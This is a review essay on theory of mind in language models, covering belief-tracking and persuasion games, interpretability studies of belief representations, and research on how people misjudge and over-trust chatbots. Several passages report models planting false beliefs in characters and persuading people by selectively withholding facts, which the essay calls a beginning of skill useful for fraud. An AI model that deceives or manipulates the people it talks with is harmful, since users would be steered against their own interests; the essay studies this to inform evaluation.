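In *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, Ackerman (2026) tested 28 models on a text game in which the right move depends on who knows what. The player is in a room with a teammate and opponents, who come and go while objects move between containers. One of these characters will then have to name what is in a container, and a correct answer earns a point for that character's team. Before that, the player can tell or ask someone something, which loses half a point, or do nothing. If the teammate will have to answer and was out of the room when someone swapped the ball for a banana, the player should tell him. If he saw the swap, telling him loses half a point and gains nothing. If an opponent will have to answer, the player should keep quiet or lie.

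Models released before mid-2025 did no better than chance when they had to choose immediately. Newer models tracked other characters' beliefs about as well as people did, and the best models that reasoned first were nearly perfect. The human group was only ten volunteers from online channels about AI alignment. Ackerman uses it to show that the game is playable rather than to rank models against people.

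Two of the errors would matter in a tutor. Without reasoning, even the newest models could not reliably tell when they themselves were missing information and needed to ask. They also tended to tell the other character the answer whether or not he needed it. Ackerman also found that accuracy fell when a character's beliefs changed more often, while adding irrelevant events had no consistent effect on the models that answered without reasoning. This is some evidence that these models were tracking beliefs rather than matching the wording of the story.

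Creating a belief in someone else is a still harder task. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) adapted the Sally-Anne story so that the model has to create the false belief. The model receives a list of goals and meets them by moving people and objects between rooms. For example, Olivia may have to end up in the cafeteria, believing that the laptop is in the break room when it is really in reception. The model has to bring Olivia and the laptop to the break room, send Olivia to the cafeteria and only then move the laptop to reception. Harder tasks combine up to three such sets of goals, or involve what one character believes about another's belief.

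The researchers ran 600 tasks on six models. Forty people passed two practice tasks and then did 15 tasks each by dragging figures around a screen. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80 per cent of the tasks and was the only model to beat the human group. Its lead came entirely from tasks that involve a false belief, where it succeeded 80 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for people. On tasks where every belief had to be true, GPT-5 and the people both succeeded almost 90 per cent of the time. These tasks are a weak test because the player doesn't have to hide anything. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from early 2024, did as well on them as GPT-5 but completed only one of the 440 false-belief tasks.

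Slater and colleagues also turned each task into a set of questions, in which a story has already produced the beliefs and the model only has to state them. The two versions let us directly compare naming a belief with producing one. The percentages below are for the false-belief tasks, and to pass a task a model had to answer every question correctly or achieve every goal.

| | Stated the beliefs | Brought them about | Gap in points |
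|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% | −3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% | 33 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% | 45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% | 50 |
| People | not tested | 55% | – |

Three of the four stronger models were much better at stating beliefs than at producing them. Some of that difference must come from planning, since a move that achieves one goal can undo another. GPT-5 had no gap. It completed 74 tasks despite getting at least one of the matching questions wrong, and Slater and colleagues don't know why. Its result is the strongest evidence against the view that language models in general can name a belief but not use it.

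The evidence comes from a simplified world in which characters go where the player sends them, notice everything that happens in the room and never wonder why they are being moved. Slater and colleagues also report that GPT-5's success varied more than people's across the five settings, which included a hospital and a wedding reception, and suggest that the model may not have a single general ability. The difference was small. On false-belief tasks, GPT-5's success rate had a standard deviation of about four percentage points across the settings, compared with about two for people. With only 88 such tasks per setting, chance alone could produce a spread of four points.

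All the models were better at producing true beliefs in others than false ones, which the researchers find somewhat reassuring. But people show the same pattern, and the difference for GPT-5 was only about eight points. A model that can keep Olivia from seeing a laptop being moved, so that she is wrong about where it is, has the beginnings of a skill that is useful for fraud.

### Higher scores and live conversations

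If a counsellor or tutor needs applied theory of mind, a method that raises a model's test scores should also make it better with users. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried four such methods on GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* Two are prompts, one telling the model to anticipate what the user will need next and the other telling it to consider the user's point of view. The other two train the model further on theory of mind stories. Supervised fine-tuning trains it on correct answers, while reinforcement learning rewards it for reaching them. The researchers used reinforcement learning only on Llama.

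The first tests used tasks with a clear goal and a simulated user in place of a person. In one set, the user and the model worked through problems in maths, physics and moral reasoning. Overall accuracy changed by between −1.8 and +0.3 points, which is within the range of chance. The only significant change in a single subject was a 6.6-point drop in Llama's physics accuracy after supervised fine-tuning. The models showed no reliable gains in writing code or editing documents either.

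The results were better in conversations about mental health and emotional support, where the prompts generally raised empathy ratings. GPT-4o's rose from 6.5 to 6.9 on the mental health conversations. Training did more harm than the prompts. On the same conversations, Llama's ethics rating fell from 5.85 to 5.58 after supervised fine-tuning and to 5.50 after reinforcement learning. GPT-4o's ethics rating rose after fine-tuning, so the harm may be limited to weaker models.

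Finally, 100 people chose a problem that mattered to them, such as a crisis at work, and discussed it over three rounds. In each round they ranked replies from the versions of one model without knowing which was which. They showed no reliable preference for any version. In the GPT-4o group, people ranked the unmodified model first 22 per cent of the time, compared with the 25 per cent expected from choosing at random among four versions.

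Reinforcement learning on Llama shows most clearly how much test scores and performance in conversation can differ. The training raised the model's accuracy on a set of Sally-Anne-style stories from 61 to 81 per cent, but it seems to have taught the model mainly about hidden objects, the subject of those stories. In conversation, this version received the lowest ethics ratings of any version, and people ranked it first least often, only 11 per cent of the time.

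The failure of the other methods is weaker evidence, because some of them barely changed the written scores. On harder stories, the prompts and the fine-tuning raised GPT-4o's accuracy by at most three points, and the point-of-view prompt slightly lowered both models' accuracy on the easier set. The study with people was also unlikely to detect benefits from a model gradually building a better understanding of the user. After each round, the conversation continued from whichever reply the person had ranked first, so the versions shared one conversation instead of each having its own.

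### Persuading someone who volunteers nothing

In these experiments, higher scores did not bring clear success with users. A model can also succeed with people while failing a test of theory of mind. The best evidence for this is from MindGames, a persuasion game that Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025) designed for *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* The game measures whether a persuader can find out what someone believes and wants, then plan what to say to change that person's decision.

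The persuader and a listener discuss three policy proposals, each of which affects three things, such as the safety of AI, the speed of its development and public trust in it. That makes nine facts. The persuader knows all of them and wants the listener to choose proposal A. The listener is missing four, and starts out preferring C. Two of the missing facts would bring her round to A, but if she learned all four she would choose B. The persuader therefore has to reveal the right two and keep quiet about the others. Someone who reveals *n* facts at random, possibly repeating some, wins with probability

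(7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first factor is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts, and the second is the chance of hitting both useful ones if the harmful ones are avoided. Their product peaks at about 7.5 per cent, at six facts.

In the first version of the game, the listener was a program that always chose the proposal that best fitted its assigned values. It answered questions truthfully but gave no other information. The persuader could see the listener's information and values in half the games and had to ask about them in the other half. When these details were visible, OpenAI's o1-preview won 78 per cent of its games, compared with 22 per cent for people. When they were hidden, o1-preview won 18 per cent and people won 29 per cent.

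In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), the same group repeated the experiment with a later model, o3, and then used people as listeners instead of the program. Some of these people acted on values the researchers had assigned them, and others acted on their own values. The table shows how often the listener chose the persuader's proposal.

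| Listener | What the listener knows and wants | o3 | Human persuaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | hidden | 6% | 29% |
| Program | visible | 65% | 22% |
| Person with assigned values | hidden | 51% | 34% |
| Person with assigned values | visible | 66% | 35% |
| Person with own values | hidden | 43% | 37% |
| Person with own values | visible | 94% | 54% |

Against the silent program, o3 did no better than chance. With human listeners, it did at least as well as the human persuaders, and reliably better when it could see what the listeners knew and wanted. The results in the last rows are the least certain. The 94 per cent comes from 18 games, and the researchers discarded about 60 per cent of all the games with human listeners, mostly because the listener's first choice didn't match his values.

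The transcripts suggest why o3 lost to the program. When it had to find out the program's preferences, o3 asked 4.7 questions and revealed 5.3 facts per game, while people asked 6.1 questions and revealed 2.5 facts. Revealing as many facts as o3 did is likely to give away a harmful one. The model could withhold facts, since it won most games when it could see which ones to withhold, but here it started revealing them before it had found out the program's preferences.

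It is less clear what o3's failure implies about its underlying ability. Moore and colleagues think that people have a causal model of other minds and that o3 relies on associations between what people say and what tends to persuade them. They acknowledge other explanations, such as poor planning over several steps or confusion caused by the listener's unnatural behaviour. In their 2025 study, o1-preview's success with hidden information rose from 20 to 60 per cent when it was first shown an example of a well-played game, and to 80 per cent when it had to choose explicitly between asking and revealing on each turn. Each figure comes from only 20 games, but the gains resemble the effect of a reminder on SimpleToM, in that the model could use the information once something prompted it to get it. GPT-5's success at producing beliefs is another reason not to treat o3's failure as a limit on language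 models in general.

When the listeners were people with assigned values that o3 couldn't see, it asked an average of only 0.4 questions a game and still won half the games. Moore and colleagues calculated that o3 would have won only 2 per cent of those games if the program had heard the same arguments. People differ from the program in ways that help a persuader. They mention what they care about without being asked, and when two proposals look equally good they may pick the one the other person wants, whereas the program always stuck with its first choice. People can also change their values, and in one transcript o3 argued that tight safety controls often hide problems. By their assigned values, the listeners' choices were almost never worse than the program's and were better in about a fifth of games, so they were not simply being fooled.

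### When it matters how a model succeeds

One could conclude that theory of mind doesn't matter much for these roles, because the human persuaders also made little use of it. They asked about six questions a game when the program forced them to, but fewer than two when talking to people. If ordinary conversation supplies most of what a speaker needs to know, a model that converses well might be adequate.

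That view is reasonable for persuasion, where success means the other person does what the persuader wants. A therapist or tutor succeeds only if the client or student is better off. A stream of good general arguments may well convince a student that she understands decimals while leaving her as confused as before. Her agreement would count as success in MindGames even though the tutoring had failed.

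A model may be able to manipulate people without understanding them, so a low score on theory of mind should not reassure an evaluator. The model o3 scored at chance on the stricter test but was still at least as persuasive as the human participants. An evaluator who is worried about manipulation has to measure the model's influence on people directly.

Theory of mind probably matters most for users who, like the program, volunteer nothing. A client may hide suicidal thoughts. A student often can't say what she has misunderstood, because she doesn't know she has misunderstood anything. When information was hidden, o3 succeeded 51 per cent of the time with people who were assigned values and 6 per cent of the time with the program. If nine users in ten are forthcoming, a product could have good average results and still fail almost all the others. Developers can check for this before release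 by giving some simulated users something to hide and reporting the results for those users separately.

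## How models arrive at their answers

Two models with the same score can fail on different cases, so it helps an evaluator to know how a model reaches its answers. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes models trained on taxi rides in Manhattan that predicted the next turn almost perfectly, but did very badly once researchers added legal but unusual detours. The street map implied by their predictions was full of impossible streets and flyovers, but these errors would not have been noticeable on ordinary rides.

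### Reading activations and changing them

A language model turns each word of its input into a long list of numbers, called activations, and revises these lists in a series of layers. In each layer, units called attention heads carry information from earlier words to later ones. The activations at the last word of a question then contain the information the model uses to begin its answer.

Researchers study this process in two main ways. The first is probing, in which they record the activations while the model reads many stories, then train a simple classifier to tell from them what a character believes. If the classifier also works on new stories, the activations contain that information, though the model may not be using it.

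In a causal intervention, researchers change some of a model's activations and check how this affects its answer. In an example from *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026), a model reads "Anna believes the cup is blue" and answers "blue" when asked what Anna thinks. The researchers then replace only a small part of the activations with the same part from a run in which the colour was red. The answer changes to "red", so that part carried the colour. They caution that a search for activations that change the answer may find some that the model doesn't rely on in normal use, so they compare each result with the effect of random changes.

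### What Noor believes and what is in the pitcher

In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) used both methods on Mistral-7B, a small model. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version of the story but not in the other. The researchers added a statement to the story, such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk". They then trained two probes on each attention head, one to predict whether the statement was true and the other to predict whether Noor believed it.

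The truth of the statement could be predicted from many heads. Most heads carried no information about Noor's belief, but probes on a group in the middle layers predicted it correctly more than 80 per cent of the time. Whether Noor believes the statement depends on both what it says and whether she saw the swap, so a probe this simple can succeed only if the model has already combined the two.

Zhu and colleagues then pushed Mistral's activations towards the pattern for "Noor believes this, but it is false". The model's accuracy rose from 33 to 66 per cent on false-belief questions but fell from 95 to 85 per cent on true-belief questions. Random pushes made almost no difference. The same method raised the false-belief accuracy of another small model, DeepSeek-7B, from 47 to 74 per cent. But the share of stories on which it got both versions right only rose from 37 to 38 per cent, so the push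 seems mostly to have replaced errors on false-belief questions with errors on true-belief questions.

The pattern found with questions about belief also helped Mistral a little in predicting what the character would do, raising its accuracy on the false-belief versions from 30 to 40 per cent. Explicit and applied theory of mind therefore appear to rely on some of the same internal processes in this model.

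The textbook by van Duijn and colleagues also describes work by Bortoletto and colleagues on several families of models. The models' representations of the facts were fairly stable, but their representations of other people's beliefs shifted with changes in wording that should not have mattered. This may be partly why models of that period did poorly on altered tests.

### From a mismatch to an answer

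*Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) examines how a model gets from a story to its answer. The study mainly used Qwen2.5-14B, a model from Alibaba with 48 layers and 1,920 attention heads. In one story, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives on, and then the owner moves it to Juniper Lane. In another version, she watches the move. The model has to say where Alice would go to find the truck.

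They also wrote matching problems that don't involve anyone's beliefs. In some, a photographer takes a picture of the truck before or after it moves, and the question is where the photograph shows it. Others are short Python programs that either copy a list or give the same list a second name, then change the original. The copy keeps the old value, much as Alice keeps her old belief, while the second name gives the new value.

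The researchers took one head's output at the end of one prompt, put it in the same place in another prompt, and measured how far the model's preference moved between the two possible answers. Doing this for every head revealed two main steps:

1. Heads in the middle layers (29 to 35) signal whether the belief, photograph or list is out of date.
2. Heads in later layers (36 to 46) retrieve the answer. The signal helps to direct them to the old location or the current one.

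The evidence for the first step comes from pairs of stories with the same answer. In one, Alice misses the truck's move from Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane. In the other, she watches it move from Juniper Lane to Elm Avenue. She would go to Elm Avenue in both stories, but her belief is out of date only in the first. When the researchers copied the output of one of the middle-layer heads from the first story into the second, the model's answer shifted towards "Juniper Lane", which is the wrong answer in both stories. A head that only carried the words "Elm Avenue" could not have had this effect.

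Other pairs changed the answer but not whether Alice was mistaken, and these identified the later heads. When both changed, each head's effect was close to the sum of its effects in the two separate experiments, with a correlation of 0.98, as expected if the two steps are largely separate.

Sahin and colleagues tested the link between the steps by altering the mismatch signal just before layer 42. In false-belief stories, the later heads had drawn mostly on the old location. With the signal removed, these heads drew more on the current location.

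Largely the same heads detected a mismatch in all three kinds of problem. The researchers also took the signal from one kind of problem and added it while the model worked on another. The table shows how far this moved the model's preference, as a percentage of the effect of the problem's own signal.

| Question about | Signal from beliefs | Signal from photographs | Signal from code |
|---|---|---|---|
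| A character's belief | 100% | 111% | 75% |
| A photograph | 68% | 100% | 23% |
| A Python list | 36% | 39% | 100% |

The signal from photographs worked on beliefs at least as well as the signal from beliefs did. This is good evidence that the model has not just memorised Sally-Anne stories, because a memorised story would not help with a Python list. Sahin and colleagues concede that the model could still be following a very abstract template. They found no mechanism specific to beliefs but don't rule one out.

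The mismatch signal is also only part of how the model answers. Removing it from false-belief stories lowered accuracy from 96.9 to 94.2 per cent, while a random change of the same size lowered it to 94.7. Adding the signal to true-belief stories had a larger effect, lowering accuracy from 92.9 to 64.4 per cent, compared with 85.8 for a random change. The model's preferences shifted a lot in both cases, but in false-belief stories they rarely shifted enough to change the answer. The model probably has other ways of reaching the answer that this study didn't find.

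Other studies support parts of this account. Sahin and colleagues found the same two steps in Google's Gemma-2-27B, although they didn't repeat all the experiments on that model. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) found that three models with about 3 billion parameters use much the same mechanism to separate reality from beliefs, fiction, the past and hypothetical situations.

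In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) studied a much larger model, Meta's Llama-3-70B. In their stories, Bob might fill one container with beer and Carla another with coffee. The model keeps track of who handled what by order of appearance, and looks up the drink only when a question requires it. Natalie Shapira's earlier Clever Hans study had attributed models' success to shallow shortcuts, but she and her co-authors report strong evidence here of a systematic solution. They tested only stories for which the model answered correctly, so their account explains its successes better than its failures.

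### How far word statistics go

Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, used models to ask how much of people's performance on false-belief tests could come from patterns in text. They gave 192 short passages to 41 models with public weights. In one, David stores wine in the garage, and Marta moves it to the fridge, either in front of him or while he is out. The passage ends "David thinks the wine is in the", and the researchers compared the probabilities each model gave to "garage" and "fridge" as the next word.

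Only 14 of the 41 models gave answers that reliably depended on whether the character had seen the move. The best models were right 74.5 per cent of the time and the average model 56.4 per cent, compared with 82.7 per cent for people. Larger models did better. No model's probabilities fully accounted for how much people's answers depended on what the character had seen. Trott and colleagues conclude that people may rely on something beyond the statistics of language.

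Word statistics could, however, explain a smaller effect. People were more likely to choose the old location when the sentence said that the character "thinks" the object is there than when it said he "looks for" it there. The models had the same bias, and the size of the effect in people was close to the average across models. This may be because writers often use "thinks" for beliefs that are doubtful or false. A tutoring system whose reasoning uses the phrase "the student thinks" might therefore be slightly too likely to infer a misconception.

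The conclusion about people depends heavily on which models were in the sample. If a larger model trained only on text matched people on these passages, there would be much less reason to think people need anything more. Trott and colleagues left out the leading commercial models because their developers don't disclose enough about the training.

Trott and colleagues' results also make it harder to generalise from Sahin and colleagues' work. Qwen2.5-14B got over 90 per cent of the food-truck questions and others like them right, but every Qwen2.5 model that Trott and colleagues tested, including one with 72 billion parameters, scored below 75 per cent on their passages. The formats differed, which may explain some of the gap. Even so, Sahin and colleagues traced the mechanism on stories that the model usually answers correctly, and it's unclear which step fails on harder ones.

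### The same choice in two settings

Outside researchers can't examine GPT-4o's activations because OpenAI has not released the model's weights. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for patterns in its answers. The paper argues that theory of mind is a causal model of how beliefs and desires lead to actions. A system with such a model should reason the same way about situations that differ only on the surface, and its explanations of what people do should fit its predictions.

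In the first setting, Jason stands next to a box, about 50 steps from a basket. Each contains apples, oranges or both. He can't see inside, but he has beliefs about the contents and may dislike one of the fruits. He should walk to the basket only if he thinks the box has nothing he likes. The researchers asked GPT-4o which container he would open in all 243 combinations. Its answers fitted a rule-based model of human reasoning better than they fitted versions of that model that ignored beliefs, desires or distance. This was an easy test, since always answering "box" would have agreed with the full model 85 per cent of the time.

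They then set the same problem at a film festival. A film starting in 5 minutes replaced the box, a film starting in 90 minutes replaced the basket, and genres replaced the fruits. GPT-4o's predictions of what the character would do in the two settings had a correlation of only 0.48. The correlation was 0.78 for its inferences about beliefs, but 0.18 for its inferences about desires.

GPT-4o was also inconsistent within each setting. A model that infers from Jason's walk to the basket that he dislikes apples should also predict the walk when told that he dislikes apples, but GPT-4o didn't do this reliably. A tutor with the same weakness might attribute a student's mistake to one misconception and then set an exercise that makes sense only if she had a different one.

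The low correlation for actions is weaker evidence than the inconsistency. A 90-minute wait is a much bigger burden than a 50-step walk, so a sensible person might also answer differently in the two settings. Muchovej and colleagues report no human answers to the same questions, so there is no human correlation to compare with 0.48. They also tested only one model, in November 2024. A school or clinic without access to a model's activations can still use their method by rewriting a case in a new setting and checking whether the model's advice stays the same.

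### Beliefs that were never true

It may not matter for deployment that a model treats Alice's belief much like an old photograph. A region of the human brain, the right temporoparietal junction, responds more to false beliefs than to false photographs, and the standard view is that people have mechanisms dedicated to thinking about minds. But psychologists still disagree about how people work out what others think, according to the textbook by van Duijn and colleagues. People may rely on general mechanisms too, and we trust therapists without knowing which kind they use.

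The more serious worry is that this mechanism may not cover the beliefs that matter most in these roles. Alice's belief was true until the truck moved, so the story contains the old location for the model to retrieve. A student's belief that 0.15 is larger than 0.3 was never true, and she may never state it, so the tutor may have to infer it from her wrong answers. Steele and colleagues found that a model represents beliefs it has to infer in much the same place as beliefs the text states outright. But in their experiments, the model only had to infer beliefs from what a character had seen.

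Unlike a photograph, a person's belief can also change. Alice, for example, would start to question hers once she found Elm Avenue empty. Sahin and colleagues did not test stories in which a belief changes more than once, or in which one character has a belief about another character's belief.

Most of these experiments also looked at how a model chooses the first word of a short answer. The reasoning models that de Haan and colleagues found to be more robust write out many steps before answering, and the computation that matters most may be spread across those steps. Van Duijn and colleagues say the decisive experiment would be to change a model's representation of someone's belief while it plays a cooperative game in which nobody asks about beliefs. As far as they know, nobody has done this.

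## How people judge a model's social ability

A head teacher choosing a tutoring system will try it for half an hour, like some of its answers, and decide what else she can trust it with. She will probably never see its activations or its scores on altered tests. Much of the competence gap comes from mistakes people make in judgments like hers. Researchers can study those mistakes without settling whether the model has theory of mind.

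### ELIZA

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA between 1964 and 1966. IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* credits it as the first program designed for conversation with people. The program searched the user's typed sentence for a keyword and applied a rule attached to that word. Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, gives the example "It seems that you hate me". The program finds "you" and "me", discards everything before "you", and puts the word between them into a stock phrase to produce "What makes you think I hate you". It would do the same with any other verb. If it found no keyword, it could reply with a remark such as "Please go on".

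ELIZA's best-known set of rules imitated a psychotherapist who mostly turns the client's words into questions. Weizenbaum chose this role because a therapist can seem to know almost nothing about the world without looking ignorant. If you tell a psychiatrist that you went for a long boat ride and she replies "Tell me about boats", you assume she has a reason for asking. Users made the same assumption about ELIZA, and so credited it with insight it didn't have.

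Weizenbaum reports that some people who tried ELIZA were very hard to convince that it was not human. He gives no numbers, so this is an anecdote, but nothing the program understood could explain their belief. He thought the illusion was dangerous because people were starting to base important decisions on computer output. His test of understanding was whether a listener can draw valid conclusions from what it is told, and ELIZA discarded nearly everything it was told. He also admitted that one of his main aims was to hide the program's lack of understanding. A useful program would have to reveal what it did not understand so that the user could supply the missing information.

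A current language model passes many tests that ELIZA would fail, so a user who feels that the model understands them may be partly right. It is harder to predict what the model will get right next.

### From one answer to the next

People judge a model's social ability by generalising from the answers they have seen it give. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) call this the human generalization function in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* The function takes one question and a model's answer to it, and gives the probability a person then assigns to the model getting another question right.

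The researchers collected 18,972 examples, using questions from 79 tasks in two standard sets of test questions for language models. Each participant estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise the estimate. For most random pairs of questions, people kept their original estimates. They learn little about a model's arithmetic, for instance, from its right answer about a television sitcom. The researchers therefore trained a small language model, BERT, to find pairs that did change people's estimates. By BERT's estimate, a wrong answer changes someone's expectations 46 per cent of the time and a right answer 32 per cent.

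Some of these inferences went wrong in ways that would be surprising in a person. Meta's Llama-2-70B correctly identified which positions Alice and Claire held after some players swapped places in a football match, then failed a nearly identical problem. It also answered correctly that Hume based morality on sympathy, but failed to identify which of two short scenarios described something clearly wrong. Saxena and colleagues measured a similar gap between naming a belief and using it. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) cites later work on the same pattern by Mancoridis and colleagues, who call it "potemkin understanding", as when a model might define a metaphor correctly and then fail to recognise one.

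A model can therefore become less useful as it becomes more capable. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus, but not simpler single-variable calculus. After trying the first model, users ask it only arithmetic questions, and it answers them all correctly. After trying the second, they conclude that it is good at mathematics and ask it arithmetic and both kinds of calculus questions. If the three kinds of question are equally common, it gets a third of them wrong.

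To look for this in real models, they scored how well people's expectations matched each model's answers:

score = *yb* + α(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*)

Here *y* is 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, *b* is the person's confidence that it will be right, and α is the extra weight on wrong answers. An α of 99 represents someone who would use a model only if they were at least 99 per cent sure its answer would be right. The researchers then rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1. The table shows five of the eight models.

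| Model | User needs 50% confidence | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.494 | 0.396 | 0.388 |
| Alpaca-7B | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 scores highest of the eight models when mistakes have minor consequences and lowest when the consequences are very serious. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence, and that in high-stakes settings they can do worse than smaller models on the questions people choose to give them.

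I think the reversal is the weakest part of the study. The scores in the last column differ by at most 0.013, and they are based on 500 sampled pairs of questions and BERT's estimates of what people would have believed. The rescaling also removes most of the effect of how often each model is wrong. GPT-4 makes far fewer mistakes than Alpaca, so a cautious user could still be better off with GPT-4. With α at 99, the score depends almost entirely on how confident people were about answers that turned out to be wrong, and that confidence comes out at a little over 60 per cent for every model. So people were poor at anticipating failures, which are the cases a clinic has to worry about, and the failures of more capable models were no easier to anticipate.

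### What is hard for people

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, offer an explanation of why these inferences go wrong. When we judge a person, we treat success on a hard problem as strong evidence of ability and failure on an easy one as strong evidence against it. They argue that people judge AI in the same way, using their sense of what is hard for humans:

perceived difficulty for AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for AI

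The larger λ is, the more a person projects human difficulty onto the machine.

The test used 414 school mathematics problems. ChatGPT (the GPT-3.5 version of August 2023) got 82 per cent right, and did about equally well on problems that people find easy and hard. Participants expected it to do worse on the problems that people find hard. For every ten points by which a problem was harder for people, they lowered their estimate of ChatGPT's chances by about three points, compared with about six and a half when predicting another person's answer. They also lost more confidence in ChatGPT after it failed an easy problem than after it failed a hard one.

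In a second experiment, participants chose 60 times whether a human or the AI should do a problem, and saw each time whether their choice had succeeded. The AI got 66 per cent right on both the easy and the hard set, while humans got 78 per cent right on the easy set and 23 per cent on the hard set. The best policy was therefore to give the AI only the hard problems. For one group, the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot. For the other, the researchers described it as a black box. In the chatbot group, 34 per cent ended up giving the AI every problem, compared with 15 per cent in the black-box group. The best policy was found by 55 per cent of the chatbot group and 73 per cent of the black-box group. Each group had fewer than 60 people, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

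The same habit can make people trust a system too little. Dewey is a chatbot that answers parents' questions on the website ParentData.org. Most of its answers are very useful, but it sometimes answers the wrong question. Dreyfuss and Raux showed about 900 current or expectant parents some of these mistakes. If someone asks which brand of car seat to buy, for example, a person might misread the question and explain where to install the seat, but an answer about the best brand of baby food would seem bizarre. Other parents had rated the two kinds of mistake as equally useless. Yet 49 per cent of participants who saw the reasonable mistakes then chose a link to Dewey over a link to parenting articles, compared with 39 per cent of those who saw the strange ones. Only 3.3 per cent of the first group and 1.3 per cent of the second went on to use Dewey.

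The parents misjudged a good product. In a therapy or tutoring system, I would worry more about errors that look reasonable, because they leave the user's trust largely intact.

Theory of mind scores are also misleading because people project human abilities onto models. Someone who hears that a model can say what Anne thinks Sally thinks will assume that it can also do what people find much easier, such as noticing a flower on top of a suitcase. The reasoning models that de Haan and colleagues tested failed to notice the flower.

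### Expecting a model to choose as we would

A negotiator also has to know what its client would want. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025) asked 300 Americans to make nine decisions about money, then predict what an AI chatbot would choose on a user's behalf. Participants earned a bonus for predictions close to GPT-4o's average choice.

| Decision | People chose | People's prediction for the AI | GPT-4o chose |
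|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens, out of 100, to give to a stranger | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| Tokens, out of 100, to bet on a 35% chance of tripling them | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Cooperating in a one-round prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |
| Guessing two-thirds of the group's average guess (0 to 100) | 51 | 49 | 24 |

In all nine decisions, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. He and colleagues score this from 0, if people expected the AI to choose exactly as people do, to 1, if they predicted its choices perfectly. The scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.20.

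People also expected the AI to resemble them personally. For every ten extra tokens a participant gave away in the first decision, they predicted that the AI would give about three and a half more. Participants could have been repeating their earlier answers, so the researchers added a tenth decision that no participant had made before, about how much of 200 tokens to give away. More generous people again predicted a more generous AI. People with more experience of AI did not make more accurate predictions.

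Another 300 people predicted other people's choices, and projected their own choices onto them to about the same degree. Their average predictions were much more accurate, though, because people tend to choose similarly. Projecting one's own choices therefore works well enough for predicting other people, but not for predicting a model.

He and colleagues also show mathematically how better alignment could leave a user worse off. Suppose a seller has to name a price, and her loss is the square of the difference between her price and the best one. If she guesses, she loses 1 on average, and finding out more would cost too much. A model always misses by 2.1, but she notices only half of its bias and expects it to miss by 1.05. She expects to lose 1.10 by using it, so she guesses. Then the developer improves the model so that it misses by 1.9. She now expects to lose only 0.90, so she lets the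 model set the price. She actually loses 3.61, much more than she would have lost on average by guessing.

In this experiment, GPT-4o had no information about its user and had to answer without reasoning first. A product that asked for the client's preferences could match them better, and He and colleagues accept that newer models may behave more as people expect. They think people's tendency to expect the model to share their preferences will last longer, because people with different preferences were all trying to predict the same choice.

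### Warmth and visible thinking

Developers can also change how much people trust a system by changing its manner. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) had 115 people, mostly young adults, chat with versions of Google's Gemini 2.0 and rate the chatbot on seven-point scales. The researchers varied the chatbot's warmth and competence for about half of the participants, and its cognitive empathy (working out what someone feels) and affective empathy (sharing the feeling) for the rest.

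Competence raised trust the most, by 2.3 points from its lowest level to its highest. Warmth added 0.6 points and cognitive empathy 0.5. Affective empathy had no detectable effect on trust, though it made the chatbot seem more human. The effect of competence is probably reassuring, since a chatbot instructed to be less capable presumably gave worse answers. The effect of warmth is harder to justify, because a friendlier tone at the same level of competence gives no obvious reason to think an answer about biology is more likely to be correct. But Kadambi and colleagues did not check the answers, so they can't say how much of the extra trust was misplaced.

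*Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026) provides cleaner evidence by testing the "thinking" that many chatbots display before they reply. In the study, 234 people described a habit they wanted to change and a situation that had upset them. GPT-4o wrote every reply from the same instructions. Before the reply, one group saw a sentence or two, shown for five seconds, about the chatbot's wish to be empathetic and non-judgemental. Another group saw a similar statement about relying on expert knowledge, and the third saw no thinking.

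Expert-sounding thinking raised the combined score for understanding and trust from 61.7 to 71.6 out of 100. That score combines one question about trust with three about whether the chatbot understood the user, so trust alone may have risen by a different amount. Emotional thinking raised perceived empathy from 45.8 to 55.6 and made the chatbot seem warmer. Neither kind of thinking reliably changed ratings of competence.

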